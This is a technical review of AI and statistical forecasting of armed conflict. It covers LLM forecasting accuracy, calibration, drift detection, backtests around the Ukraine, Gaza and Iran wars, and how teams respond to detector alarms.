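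Recent results from the forecasting platform Metaculus suggest that the best AI systems are now roughly as accurate as professional forecasters. Each season, Metaculus compares new forecasts from a team of ten professionals with those from a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, when the teams shared 99 questions, according to Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the AI team's summer score was −0.26, which is not statistically different from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest that ended in September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times'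 *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Some of this accuracy may come from copying market prices. On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives the model the current market price, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 2026, at least 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none demonstrably beat it. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that newer models don't need to copy. When they blocked known prediction-market sites, six of their eight models still scored close to the market on the 54 questions with a market price. This matters to an agency because many of its questions have no market price to copy.

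ForecastBench includes questions based on ACLED's conflict data and questions from RAND's forecasting platform, but the announcement of parity was based on combined results for these and questions about share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia. It therefore doesn't show that AI systems match experts at forecasting wars. Policymakers also ask conditional questions, such as how much a ceasefire would lower the risk of famine. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

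### Twenty-two conflict zones

Nemkova asked two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, to predict whether conflict in a country would escalate, meaning that deaths over 30 days would exceed 130% of the recent level. The 660 test cases cover 22 countries from about September 2023 to February 2026, and 132 of them were escalations. To estimate how much the models had read about each conflict, Nemkova divided the number of English-language articles about it by the number of events ACLED recorded. The ratio ranged from 0.29 for Myanmar to 63.9 for Israel.

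The score in this study, F1, combines precision (the share of predicted escalations that happened) with recall (the share of escalations that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | Up to 2 articles per event | 2 to 10 | Over 10 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict escalation | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
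| Llama, country and date only | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, country and date only | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

Without event counts, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted no escalations in the 120 cases from the most-covered countries, so it missed all five that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023. The regression predicted all five, with 17 false alarms.

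Nemkova's experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that language models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting. A model given only a country's name and a date cannot distinguish a quiet month from a violent one after its training cutoff, so it can hardly avoid repeating its forecasts. The regression received eleven figures on recent violence, including the two-week baseline from which the study measures escalation. Only the regression could therefore use the fact that deaths are more likely to rise by 30% after an unusually quiet fortnight.

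In a more informative test, both models received three months of ACLED event counts, and both scored worse overall. The counts left out deaths and the most recent month, so the regression kept an advantage. Even so, when GPT-4o predicted escalation in the least-covered countries, it was right 18.6% of the time, whereas random guesses would have been right 25.2% of the time. Llama made some use of the counts in these countries. Its precision rose from 25.2% to 30%, but its F1 fell because it predicted far fewer escalations.

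The study doesn't separate months before the models' cutoffs from months after, but leakage would have helped the language models, so it can't explain their poor scores. The models' age is a bigger concern, though Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer ones. Searching for news improved every model's overall score, but on geopolitics it helped little or not at all on average, and it made Kimi K3 clearly worse. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because news coverage of open geopolitical questions is mostly commentary and competing predictions.

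Drift is especially hard to detect in a model that bases its answers on the country alone, because it will keep giving the same answers after conditions there change.

### The first week of the Middle East war

Li and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, on a war that began after their training cutoffs. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, from the eve of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran to Iran's apology to its neighbours, and wrote 42 questions with verifiable answers. At each moment, the models received only news published earlier, from a pool that grew from 158 to 1,787 articles.

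On the eve of the strikes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a low probability that the United States would prefer sanctions or diplomacy, because the country had already deployed such a large force. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave more weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva. Li and colleagues judge the models more reliable on energy and shipping than on politics. For example, Gemini rated British involvement as moderately to highly likely, partly because opposition politicians were demanding it.

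Iran and Israel had fought a contained war in June 2025, and once the new strikes began, several models explained why that war was now a poor guide, a result directly relevant to drift. Claude wrote that Iran's leaders had already survived one American attack and were less afraid of total war. A statistical detector can't give such a reason. But the study followed only a crisis that did escalate, so it provides no false alarm rate for such warnings.

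One quoted answer may also reflect a leak. Li and colleagues date it to 28 February, but it discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader, which their timeline places on 3 March. Either a publisher updated an article after its stated time, or the quotation is misdated.

### Revising a forecast

Bayes' rule sets a standard for how far a piece of news should move a forecast:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the news if war is coming ÷ chance of the news if it isn't)

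If the risk of war is 10% and a new report is four times as likely to appear before a war as at other times, the forecast should rise to about 31%. EvolveCast, a 2025 test that Li and colleagues summarise, found that language models usually revise their forecasts too little, and inconsistently. A model with this weakness will be slow to drop a view it formed before its training cutoff.

In the Middle East study, the models at first predicted rapid containment and later described a long war of attrition. None predicted a world war at any of the 11 moments. The researchers asked each question separately, without giving the models their earlier forecasts. The change therefore shows that the models gave different answers when given different news, but not that they revise forecasts well.

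Models can also give too much weight to the wrong news. Wang and colleagues classed a forecast as bad if its average error was higher than that of always forecasting 50%. With search, forecasts went from bad to good on 41 questions and from good to bad on 11. In some of the 11, the model gave more weight to a specific but unofficial report, such as a launch date circulating on social media, than to a newer official statement. That would be a serious weakness in intelligence work, since an opponent can easily plant such reports.

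### Stated confidence

The probability a model gives is the easiest warning signal to get, if it can be trusted. Wang and colleagues tested this on events after the cutoff by sorting each model's forecasts into ten bins and measuring the average gap between the stated probability and how often the events happened. With search, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, but the gap was 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts would show a gap of about 0.06 by chance if 287 questions were spread evenly over the bins. GPT-6 Astra's probabilities may therefore be close to right, while Claude's were probably too high or too low by a meaningful amount.

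Accuracy varied widely by topic. On an index where a constant 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the models averaged 63.2 on health, 49.8 on weather and 49.1 on culture. Calibration by topic is much harder to measure because each topic had only 13 to 77 questions, and with 25 questions, chance alone would produce a calibration gap of about 0.2. A security agency would need hundreds of resolved questions on conflict before it could trust a model's stated confidence on that topic.

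Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection*, tested the confidence of the same two older models on conflict data. They used 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine between late 2023 and early 2026, and did not separate them by cutoff. After rescaling, Llama's stated confidence predicted escalation practically no better than the base rate. Its Brier score was 0.165 or 0.166 in every version of the test. Deaths escalated in 21% of cases, so forecasting 21% every time would have scored 0.21 × 0.79, or 0.166.

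In the same study, researchers had the models diagnose their own uncertainty. After a first forecast, the model chose one of seven labels, such as "conflicting sources" or "distribution shift", and most labels led to a different instruction for a second attempt. Llama's F1 rose from 0.278 to 0.379. When the researchers assigned labels at random, Llama's F1 still rose to 0.338, which was not significantly lower than with its own labels, and GPT-4o did slightly better with random labels than with its own. Correct diagnosis can therefore explain little of the gain. On 12 other countries, the method brought no significant improvement.

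The "distribution shift" label looks weak as an alarm. Two other labels made up 93% of the diagnoses, leaving at most 7% for this one. In one passage, Nemkova and Indukuri credit the label with a large improvement in Myanmar, but in another they report that 76% of the cases there received a different label.

### Disagreement between samples and between models

An agency can ask one model the same question many times, or ask several models, and treat a wide spread of answers as a warning. Repeated sampling gave no such warning in Myanmar, where Nemkova and Indukuri ran Llama's basic forecast three times and every run missed all eight escalations. They had set the model to vary its answers very little, so a setting that allowed more variation might have produced some disagreement.

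Different models also tend to agree. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI systems forecast 104 football matches played after their training cutoffs. They made the same top pick in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. On 28 of Wang and colleagues' 287 questions, no model beat a constant forecast of 50%. Some of these shared errors came from the public record. For example, every published forecast of one film's box-office opening was too high, so models that searched found only the mistaken consensus. When most commentators expect peace, models that read them will probably all forecast peace.

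Disagreement can still be informative when it appears. The models in the Middle East study disagreed about diplomacy the day before the strikes, when the outcome was hard to predict. That is only one case, and a team that monitors disagreement would also need to know how often models disagree and no major event follows.

### Consistency checks

An agency can find some contradictions in a model's forecasts before any outcome is known. For example, the chance of war by December can't be lower than the chance of war by June, and the chances of war and no war must add up to 100%. The agency can ask the model linked questions like these and count how often the answers conflict.

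Successive forecasts of the same event allow a less obvious check. A forecaster who uses all the news properly can't predict the direction of the next revision, so

expected value of next month's forecast = this month's forecast

If forecasts for many countries tend to keep moving in the direction they moved the month before, the model is reacting too slowly. A single forecast that rises five months in a row is only weak evidence of this. The agency can detect the broader pattern years before the outcomes are known.

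None of the three conflict studies tried such checks, so how well the checks work on events after the cutoff is unknown. They would certainly miss some failures. For example, a model that gives every peaceful country a 1% risk every month would pass because its forecasts are consistent with each other. The checks also can't detect pure concept drift, because they don't use outcomes.

### Testing with new questions

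Language models can help with the shortage of outcomes because they can answer hundreds of short-term questions, such as whether a border crossing will close this week. Wang and colleagues' software can generate questions for any past date that its news archive covers and look up the answers, so an agency could retest a model after every upgrade. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 275 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the average Brier score from 0.17 to 0.20.

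The test questions need to be about security, since a model can do well on company earnings and badly on ceasefires. They also need to be replaced once a new model has trained on text that reports the answers, because they are no longer a fair test. Even with new security questions, the test mostly measures skill at forecasting small events. A fall in the score would be good evidence that something had changed, but a steady score would be much weaker evidence that the model could foresee the next war.

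## Evidence from past crises and deployed systems

Three recent wars surprised many forecasters: Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, and the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Nobody appears to have published a test of a drift detector on any of them. The evidence consists of forecast errors, fault reports and one government alert system, plus better records from medicine and epidemic forecasting.

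### What a fair backtest requires

A researcher who tests a detector on a past war must give it only what it would have had at the time:

1. Freeze the forecasting model, the detector and its thresholds at a date before the first break (the change the detector should catch).
2. Supply each month's data as they stood on release, without later corrections.
3. Define a break by a rule written beforehand, such as "monthly deaths reach 100 after a year in which they never passed 10", and include every case that meets it.
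4. Run the detector through quiet periods too, and through crises that passed without war, such as Russia's troop build-up near Ukraine in spring 2021.
5. Report the share of breaks caught, the false alarm rate and the detection delay.

The first two steps may now be difficult even for a system's own developers. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that the VIEWS database built in 2020–21 became extremely hard to maintain, and that the team has since rewritten its forecasting software.

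The third step matters because three wars are too few to show how reliably a detector catches breaks. A detector that catches only 37% of breaks has a 5% chance of catching three out of three. And 36 quiet months without an alarm are compatible with a false alarm rate of 8% a month, or almost one a year.

The second VIEWS competition came closest to this design, because its forecasts for 2018 to 2023 used only data from before each year. But the teams submitted the final versions in June 2024, when the outcomes for all six years were known. According to Hegre and colleagues, one team chose how many past months to use for each country by minimising the error "in the test set", which makes a model look more accurate than it would have been at the time. Forecasts submitted before the outcomes are known avoid this problem, and PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* gives a similar reason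 for including them in the 2020 contest.

### How hindsight flatters a detector

*Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion* (The National, July 2023) described an unusually high level of media discussion of the war in Ukraine two months before the Wagner mercenary group's mutiny. A researcher at Conflict Forecast, the project that measured the discussion, suggested that it might have signalled the mutiny. It may have, but anyone who searches the months before a known event will usually find something unusual.

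Suppose a project follows 15 news topics, as Conflict Forecast's entry in the VIEWS competition did, and calls a topic unusual when it exceeds a level that it passes in 5% of months. If the topics and months were independent, the chance of at least one unusual reading in the six months before any chosen date would be

1 − 0.95^(15 × 6) ≈ 99%

Real topics rise and fall together, so the true figure is lower. Even so, the Wagner signal is weak evidence without a count of similar rises that were not followed by an event.

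Choosing the breaks afterwards has a similar effect. If 30 wars meet a selection rule and a detector catches nine, a paper that illustrates the method with three of those nine will make it look excellent. A researcher who already knows the dates can also lower the threshold until the detector catches every war on the list. The resulting false alarms appear only in the quiet months, so a test that leaves those months out is nearly worthless. Ukraine, Israel and Iran were also chosen in hindsight, so they can show how a detector might fail but not how often.

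### Change-point studies of conflict data

Researchers have searched long records of violence for *change points*, dates on which the statistical pattern of a series shifts. These studies use data from both before and after each date, so they don't measure how soon a monthly monitor would have detected the shift. They do show how easily a detector can misclassify a change in record-keeping as a change in violence.

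*A computationally efficient, high-dimensional multiple changepoint procedure* (2020) searched for change points in the Global Terrorism Database's monthly counts of terrorist incidents in each region. The change point shared by the most regions was January 1998, when the database changed how it collected its data. More recent change points seem to match the Arab Spring and the conflict in Ukraine, which is plausible, but the matching was done by eye after the dates were known.

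*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) found strong evidence of change points in records of past wars, but their number and dates depended on the dataset and on whether deaths were divided by world population. Dividing by population added possible change points in 1883 and 1994, and two methods of choosing the number of change points then disagreed. One dataset also suggested a change in the mid-1930s, which the paper attributes to how the dataset's compilers classified the complex civil and proxy wars of that time. The paper notes that a dataset known to contain no change points would help validate the method. People who monitor conflict forecasts also lack such a dataset, because they can't be certain that any stretch of recent history is free of drift.

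A fair backtest should therefore use two lists of breaks, one for changes in the violence and one for changes in how it was recorded. An alarm in January 1998 would count as correct against the second list but as a false alarm against the first.

### Ukraine, February 2022

VIEWS had no live forecast of deaths in Ukraine because its first model of death tolls, fatalities001, only went into use in spring 2022, according to VIEWS's *About the “Forecasting fatalities in armed conflict” project*. The competition's backtest is the best substitute. *Predicting Fatalities with Pre-trained Temporal Transformers* (Macis, Tagliapietra and colleagues, 2024) reports yearly errors for a neural network entered in the competition. The table compares the network's CRPS, the competition's main error score, with that of a forecast of no deaths anywhere.

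| Year | Neural network | No deaths | Network's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12.2 | 24.1 | 50% |
| 2019 | 10.5 | 23.0 | 55% |
| 2020 | 23.8 | 32.0 | 26% |
| 2021 | 76.9 | 87.3 | 12% |
| 2022 | 119.0 | 121.0 | 2% |
| 2023 | 51.1 | 53.5 | 5% |

The network's error rose elevenfold between 2019 and 2022, but that rise is not a reliable measure of drift. Hegre and colleagues warn against comparing CRPS values from different sets of outcomes, because the score depends on how much the outcomes vary. Larger wars produce larger errors even if the model has not become worse.

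The advantage over the "no deaths" forecast is a better guide, and it had been shrinking since 2020. Monitoring it might have raised an alarm in 2021, when the war in Ethiopia was producing many of the largest errors. The alarm would have correctly indicated that the model was doing worse, but it would have given no information about Ukraine. Someone scoring the detector could count it as an early warning of the invasion or as a false alarm, which is another reason to write the scoring rules first.

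Detection based on the invasion's death toll would have taken longer. Under the Uppsala programme's current schedule, the first deaths would have entered its data on 20 March, 24 days after the invasion.

Many experts were also wrong about Ukraine, for a reason that resembles concept drift. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a survey of what analysts wrote before the war, finds that they mostly judged an invasion unlikely because it would cost Russia so much. They underestimated the regime's growing willingness to take risks and how poorly it processed information about Ukraine and the West. The troop build-up was visible, so a test on that input might well have raised an alarm, but it could not have shown that the link between the expected costs and the decision to invade had changed.

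### Israel, October 2023

The clearest public record of how a deployed forecasting model performed when a new war began comes from CAST. For September 2023, it forecast 10,747 violent events worldwide, and the actual number was 351 (3%) higher (ACLED, 2023). For October, it forecast 10,809, and the actual number was 2,583 (24%) higher. ACLED (2023) attributes much of the unexpected violence to the Hamas attack and Israel's bombardment of Gaza. Explosions and other remote attacks made up 1,983 of the extra events in October.

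The right threshold for an alarm is not obvious, even when the error jumps from 3% to 24%. If all events were independent, the monthly total would have a standard deviation of about 104. A monitor with a threshold of three such standard deviations would also have raised an alarm in September, when the forecast was close. Violent events come in clusters, so the normal variation is much larger, and measuring it requires a long record of past errors. CAST's forecasts began in March 2023, according to Weber (2025) in *Conflict Alert Flagging with Open Data Sources*, so it had no such record.

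A low worldwide error can hide large errors for individual countries. In September, when Azerbaijan seized Nagorno-Karabakh, CAST's forecast for Azerbaijan was among its five largest misses, yet its worldwide error was 3%.

The monthly reports name the five countries or territories where CAST was furthest off:

| Month | Forecast too low | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Azerbaijan, Russia, Syria | Mexico, Ukraine |
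| October 2023 | Israel, Lebanon, Palestine, Syria | Ukraine |
| November 2023 | Lebanon, Myanmar, Palestine | Israel, Ukraine |
| December 2023 | Iraq, Lebanon, Palestine, Russia | Yemen |
| February 2024 | Lebanon, Palestine | Iraq, Sudan, Syria |

CAST's forecast of total events adjusted quickly, and at 12,290 for November it closed more than half of October's shortfall. But ACLED reported that by November the forecasts were already too high for Israel and still too low for Palestine, and that those for Palestine and Lebanon were again too low in February 2024. Errors that stay in the same direction for months are better evidence of an outdated model than one large miss.

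A formal test would still have been slow to confirm it. Suppose a monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever the forecast for Palestine is too low and by 0.5 whenever it is too high, and raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. Four forecasts in a row that were too low would bring the score to about 5, and it would take eight to trigger the alarm. A team that chose to monitor Palestine after seeing the table would also lose the test's guarantee against false alarms.

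Anyone reconstructing these months from the public record faces other problems. ACLED's October update included adjusted forecasts for Israel and Palestine based on preliminary data it had not yet released, so a backtest would need the versions from before the attack. ACLED also loosened the error limit for its list of accurate forecasts. With a limit of 3%, it counted six high-activity countries for September and four for October. It raised the limit to 5% from November and counted twelve for December. The higher limit may explain some or all of the apparent recovery.

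VIEWS had a different problem in the same weeks. It uses ACLED data as an input, and its *Known issues* records that the figures for September and October 2023 did not load properly because of trouble processing data from ACLED's interface. The faulty download could have caused any alarm raised by a test on the inputs that autumn, but a researcher working from the dates alone would probably have credited the test with detecting the war. VIEWS's outcome data would have arrived late in any case. On Uppsala's current schedule, deaths on 7 October would enter the data on 20 November, 44 days later.

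ACLED recorded only 139 deaths in Israel and Palestine in the year to July 2022, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Any reasonable test would have flagged the October 2023 figure once it was in the data, so the case is better evidence about data delays than about which detector is best.

### Iran, February 2026

PRIO's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025), published before the war in Iran, lists the ten countries for which VIEWS forecast the most battle deaths in 2026. Iran was not among them. Burkina Faso ranked tenth, with a forecast of 1,200. By late April, British government notes on Iran cited at least 1,369 civilian deaths, with another 627 under review, according to a summary by Free Movement (2026). The Uppsala Conflict Data Program normally counts civilians killed in fighting between states as battle deaths, so Iran had probably passed Burkina Faso's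 forecast within two months.

This was a miss, but it doesn't show that the model had gone out of date. The published figures are averages, so a 2% chance of a war with 20,000 deaths would add only 400 deaths to Iran's forecast and could leave it off the list. Judging the model would require the full probability distributions for Iran and for countries that had similar risks but stayed at peace.

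The war also changed how information reached the databases. Iran has been under a near-total internet blackout since the fighting began, which limited and delayed reports from inside the country, according to the UK government's *IRN Country Bulletin Security situation* (2026). Meanwhile, ACLED started releasing data on the crisis every day, according to its *Middle East Special Issue* (2026). The blackout would lower the recorded number of events, and closer attention from ACLED's researchers could raise it. The number also depends on whether a database counts attacks or incidents. By 18 March the British bulletin had 6,720 attacks in 2,566 incidents, or 2.6 times as many attacks as incidents.

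The daily data could cut the detection delay to a day or two for a model built on ACLED's figures. Uppsala's data would first include deaths from the war after 20 days, and only those from its first day. The figures for March would follow on 20 April, 51 days after the first strikes.

An alarm in February might have added little for people already following Iran. Before the war, ACLED analysts were discussing repeated American strikes and a longer campaign, and said that decision-making under President Trump made American behaviour hard to predict. A useful backtest would compare the date of a detector's first alarm with the date such warnings appeared, because an alarm has little value if newspapers have already reported the risk, even if it comes before the model's next forecast.

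### Records from VIEWS, CAST and government users

Neither VIEWS nor CAST appears to publish a log of drift alarms. CAST comes closer, because every week ACLED releases accuracy figures for past forecasts alongside the new ones, and outsiders could use these figures to build their own monitor. *Model Report* (2024) summarises a peer review of CAST, though a single review can't replace a running record. VIEWS publishes its faults, including a bug in how its Markov models, which specialise in conflict onsets, handled missing data.

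Governments publish even less. PRIO knows that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, but it rarely learns how because of political sensitivities. If an official in one of these governments noticed that the forecasts had stopped making sense, the developers might never find out.

The only published test in these records of an alert system for a government user comes from Canadian defence research. The system detects events in the news rather than failures in a model. Weber's team built it for Canada's special operations command using GDELT, an automated database that collects news reports from around the world every 15 minutes. For each country, the team fitted a curve to past counts of news mentions and used it to set thresholds for periods from an hour to a day. For the United Arab Emirates, for example, the 95% threshold is 51 mentions in an hour or 424 in a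 day.

Alerts based on simple spikes were usually right but missed many events. The team got better results by giving each country an activity level, from very low to very high, based on the past 30 days, and sending an alert only when the level changed:

| Alert rule | Share of alerts that were right | Share of events caught |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | 97% | 60% |
| Gradual build-up | 83% | 46% |
| Historical high | 100% | 22% |
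| The three combined | 88% | 70% |
| Change of activity level | 79% | 97% |

These figures depend on how common events were in the test. Together with the overall accuracy of 94%, they imply that about a fifth of the test periods contained an event, and that the last rule wrongly flagged about 7% of the periods without one. If only 1% of periods contained an event, as might happen in a quieter set of countries, about one alert in eight would be right.

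Weber's team also found that CAST's forecasts mostly repeated the latest value with some noise, which made them of little use for warning. The slides support this judgement with examples but give no error figures. The judgement is consistent with the pattern after October 2023, when CAST raised its forecasts only after violence had risen.

### Image recognition in defence

A well-known military example of a model failing under new conditions, from December 2021, involves image recognition rather than forecasting. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had been trained on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for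 several missiles from almost directly above. The program's accuracy on this data was about 25%, while its confidence was 90%.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which of them caused the failure. A low-confidence alarm would have missed the failure, but a batch test on the images, or a simple record of which sensor took each one, would probably have caught the change.

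Checking the model's answers would have exposed the failure almost as fast. With a promised error rate of 10% and a true rate of 75%, the test martingale with multipliers of 3 and 7/9 reaches 20 after about four images on average. A person can check four images in minutes, but checking four monthly conflict forecasts takes more than four months. The Air Force case is therefore a poor guide to how quickly anyone could detect a failing war forecast.

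More recent defence work has dealt with the same problem, but public results are scarce. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre that works with the US Department of Defense, gives the example of a surveillance system trained on desert vehicles and then moved to snowy mountains. SEI's *Out of Distribution Detection* recommends treating out-of-distribution detection as a last line of defence, behind thorough testing and monitors for known kinds of failure, because no method is likely to catch every unreliable prediction. The article explains the methods but doesn't report how many failures they caught. SEI also offers Portend, a toolset that adds simulated drift to a model's data to help developers choose what to measure, although this tests only the changes that someone thought to simulate.

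*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested whether detectors from two software libraries could detect a switch from one public collection of civilian aerial images to another, using batches of different sizes. Larger batches generally improved detection, but by very different amounts. The Cramér–von Mises test in one library did well even with the smallest batches, while other methods needed many more images. An agency that receives thousands of images an hour can fill any of these batches quickly. However, switching collections is a large change, and a new camouflage pattern on a few vehicles would be much harder to detect.

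### Hospitals and epidemics

Hospitals learn within days whether many of their predictions were right, so they offer a better record of how deployed models perform when conditions change suddenly. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used model that warned staff at the University of Michigan's hospital of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital switched it off in April 2020 because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising false alerts.

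The number of alerts also changed elsewhere. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that alerts from the same model rose by 43% around the arrival of the first COVID-19 patients, while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled. Hospitals could detect this change without knowing which patients had sepsis. But many of the new patients were seriously ill, so hospitals could not tell false alerts from real ones by the count alone.

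This part of the hospital evidence probably also applies to models that rank reports. An agency can count how many reports pass its "urgent" threshold each day, and a sudden doubling would be just as visible. Finding the cause would be harder, because doctors could examine the patients behind the alerts, whereas an analyst may wait months to learn whether a report mattered. In laboratory tests on hospital records, including the tests of D3M, the researchers also had an advantage over the analyst because they already knew the outcomes.

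Epidemic forecasts resemble conflict forecasts because they predict counts by place and date and use past counts as a main input. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. Most models beat a simple baseline overall, but while cases were growing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. The forecasts were therefore least reliable during surges, when officials most needed them, and conflict forecasts have a similar problem at the start of a war.

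The public could see this failure because US states reported cases every week. If 95% intervals start to miss half the time, a test martingale tuned to that miss rate reaches 20 after about four outcomes. For one state, that takes about a month, which may be soon enough to matter during a wave. For one country's monthly conflict forecasts, it takes about four months plus the reporting delay, and only if someone has guessed the new miss rate in advance.

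Epidemic waves also recur more often than similar wars. The fifty US states went through several COVID-19 waves in two years, so forecasters could check whether a detector that worked in one wave worked in the next. A new war between countries may have no close match in the data for decades. The COVID-19 record is good evidence that stated uncertainty can fail badly during rapid change, and that forecasters can see the failure when outcomes are frequent. It doesn't provide a detection rate that conflict forecasters could use.

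## What to do when a detector raises an alarm

An alarm from a drift test or an unfamiliarity score indicates that something in the data has changed. It doesn't show whether the forecasts have become worse or how to fix them. *Acting on Results*, the section of the DataEval toolkit's manual on responding to alarms, advises investigating a drift alarm rather than retraining straight away. A team that skips the investigation may retrain a sound model on faulty data from a broken download. The manual deals with image data, and nobody appears to have tested its advice on conflict forecasts, but most of it applies to them too.

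### Ruling out a data fault

Evidently AI, a monitoring software company, prioritizes data-quality alerts over drift alerts when both go off together, because a model that received damaged inputs needs no retraining. But a data fault and a war can coincide, as they did for VIEWS in autumn 2023, so finding a fault doesn't rule out a war. The team has to repair the data, rerun the detector and see whether the alarm persists.

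Checking the data for a monthly conflict model probably takes a few hours. The team downloads the latest release again, compares the number of rows, zeros and missing values with last month's, and checks whether the figures for older months have changed. It also asks the data producer about new coding rules, because their effect can look exactly like a change in the violence.

Someone may have tampered with security data, and Balakrishnan and colleagues call detecting hidden, poisoned or corrupted data a critical technical challenge for warning systems. Missing data can also be a sign that conditions have changed. During Iran's internet blackout in 2026, a program that filled gaps with the previous month's values could have silenced an alarm and hidden the reason for it.

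### Finding what changed

If the alarm persists, tests on single inputs show which ones have moved, and a domain classifier shows which inputs best separate the new cases from the old. DataEval also recommends a measure of how far apart the two sets are, the Henze–Penrose divergence, which runs from about 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). One way to calculate it joins all the cases, old and new, into a single network with the shortest possible total length. If R is the number of links between an old case and a new one, then

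divergence = 1 − R(n + m) / (2nm)

for n new and m old cases. With 190 of each, about 190 of the 379 links should join old to new if nothing has changed. If only 38 do, the divergence is 0.8.

DataEval suggests calculating the divergence separately for each region, date or sensor and investigating the highest score first. This only partly avoids the penalty for running many significance tests, contrary to DataEval's claim, because the highest of 20 regional scores will look high by chance, especially if some regions contain few countries. A team should therefore compare each region's score with that region's own past scores.

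When a detector flags reports or images, the quickest clue to the cause is often a recorded attribute that the flagged cases share. DataEval measures how well each attribute predicts which cases the detector flagged. If most of the flagged reports came through one translation service, the team should check that service first, although the cause may instead be new events in the region it handles.

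The response also depends on how many cases are flagged. One flagged country in an otherwise normal month calls for a person to review that country. Many flagged cases together with a drift alarm are more serious, and DataEval describes this combination as the most likely to produce confident errors.

### Judging whether the forecasts have suffered

Recent outcomes, when they exist, are the best evidence of whether the alarm matters. When they don't, DataEval suggests checking the model's confidence. If the inputs have changed but confidence has not fallen, the team may only need to record the change and monitor more often. This advice is risky for conflict models because a model can stay confident while it is wrong, as the Air Force's target-recognition program did. A model that gives every peaceful country a 1% risk of war will give the same estimate for a country where war is about to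 start.

A team can also rerun the forecasts with the changed input set back to its old value. Suppose a new census cuts a country's recorded population by a third. If the forecast risk of fighting is 4.0% with the old figure and 4.1% with the new one, the revision hardly matters, but if it rises from 4% to 11%, somebody has to work out which forecast to believe. For a prioritisation model, the team would count how many of the top 200 reports differ between the two rankings.

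This test measures how much the model depends on the changed input. It can't show whether the input still means what it used to. Checking that requires outcomes or, for reports nobody opened, a random audit.

### Choosing a response

The cheapest and most easily reversed responses should come first:

| What the team found | First response |
|---|---|
| The data were faulty | Repair them, reissue the forecasts and tell everyone who used the old ones |
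| Inputs changed but forecasts barely moved | Record the change and monitor more often |
| One country or kind of report is unlike the training data | Add a warning label and pass the case to an analyst |
| Errors have grown in many places | Fall back on a simpler model with wider ranges |
| The change has lasted and outcomes have accumulated | Retrain, and test the new model before replacing the old one |

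Switching to a simpler model is only a partial solution. Conflictology, the benchmark that did very well in the second VIEWS competition, is a sensible fallback for wars already under way, but its forecasts only repeat what happened in a country over the past year.

For new wars, a team can fall back on an analyst's judgment. Balakrishnan and colleagues report an expert's view that current systems tend to "fight the last war", meaning the one in their training data, and that people are needed to adjust the weight given to each warning sign. In their example of subsidies, the price of bread matters more to stability in Egypt, and the price of oil matters more in Nigeria. But analysts can also rely too much on past wars, and most of them judged a Russian invasion of Ukraine unlikely while the troops were in plain view. A team that lets an analyst overrule the model should record the analyst's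 probability and score it the same way as the model's.

### Why retraining on a few weeks of crisis can backfire

New data describe current conditions better than old data do, but there are very few of them. Suppose the chance that a certain kind of crisis escalates within a month used to be 20% and has risen to 30%. The old estimate rests on many cases and is wrong by 0.10, a squared error of 0.01. An estimate from n recent outcomes is right on average, but its expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 / n. The new estimate is better only if

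0.21 / n < 0.01, so n > 21

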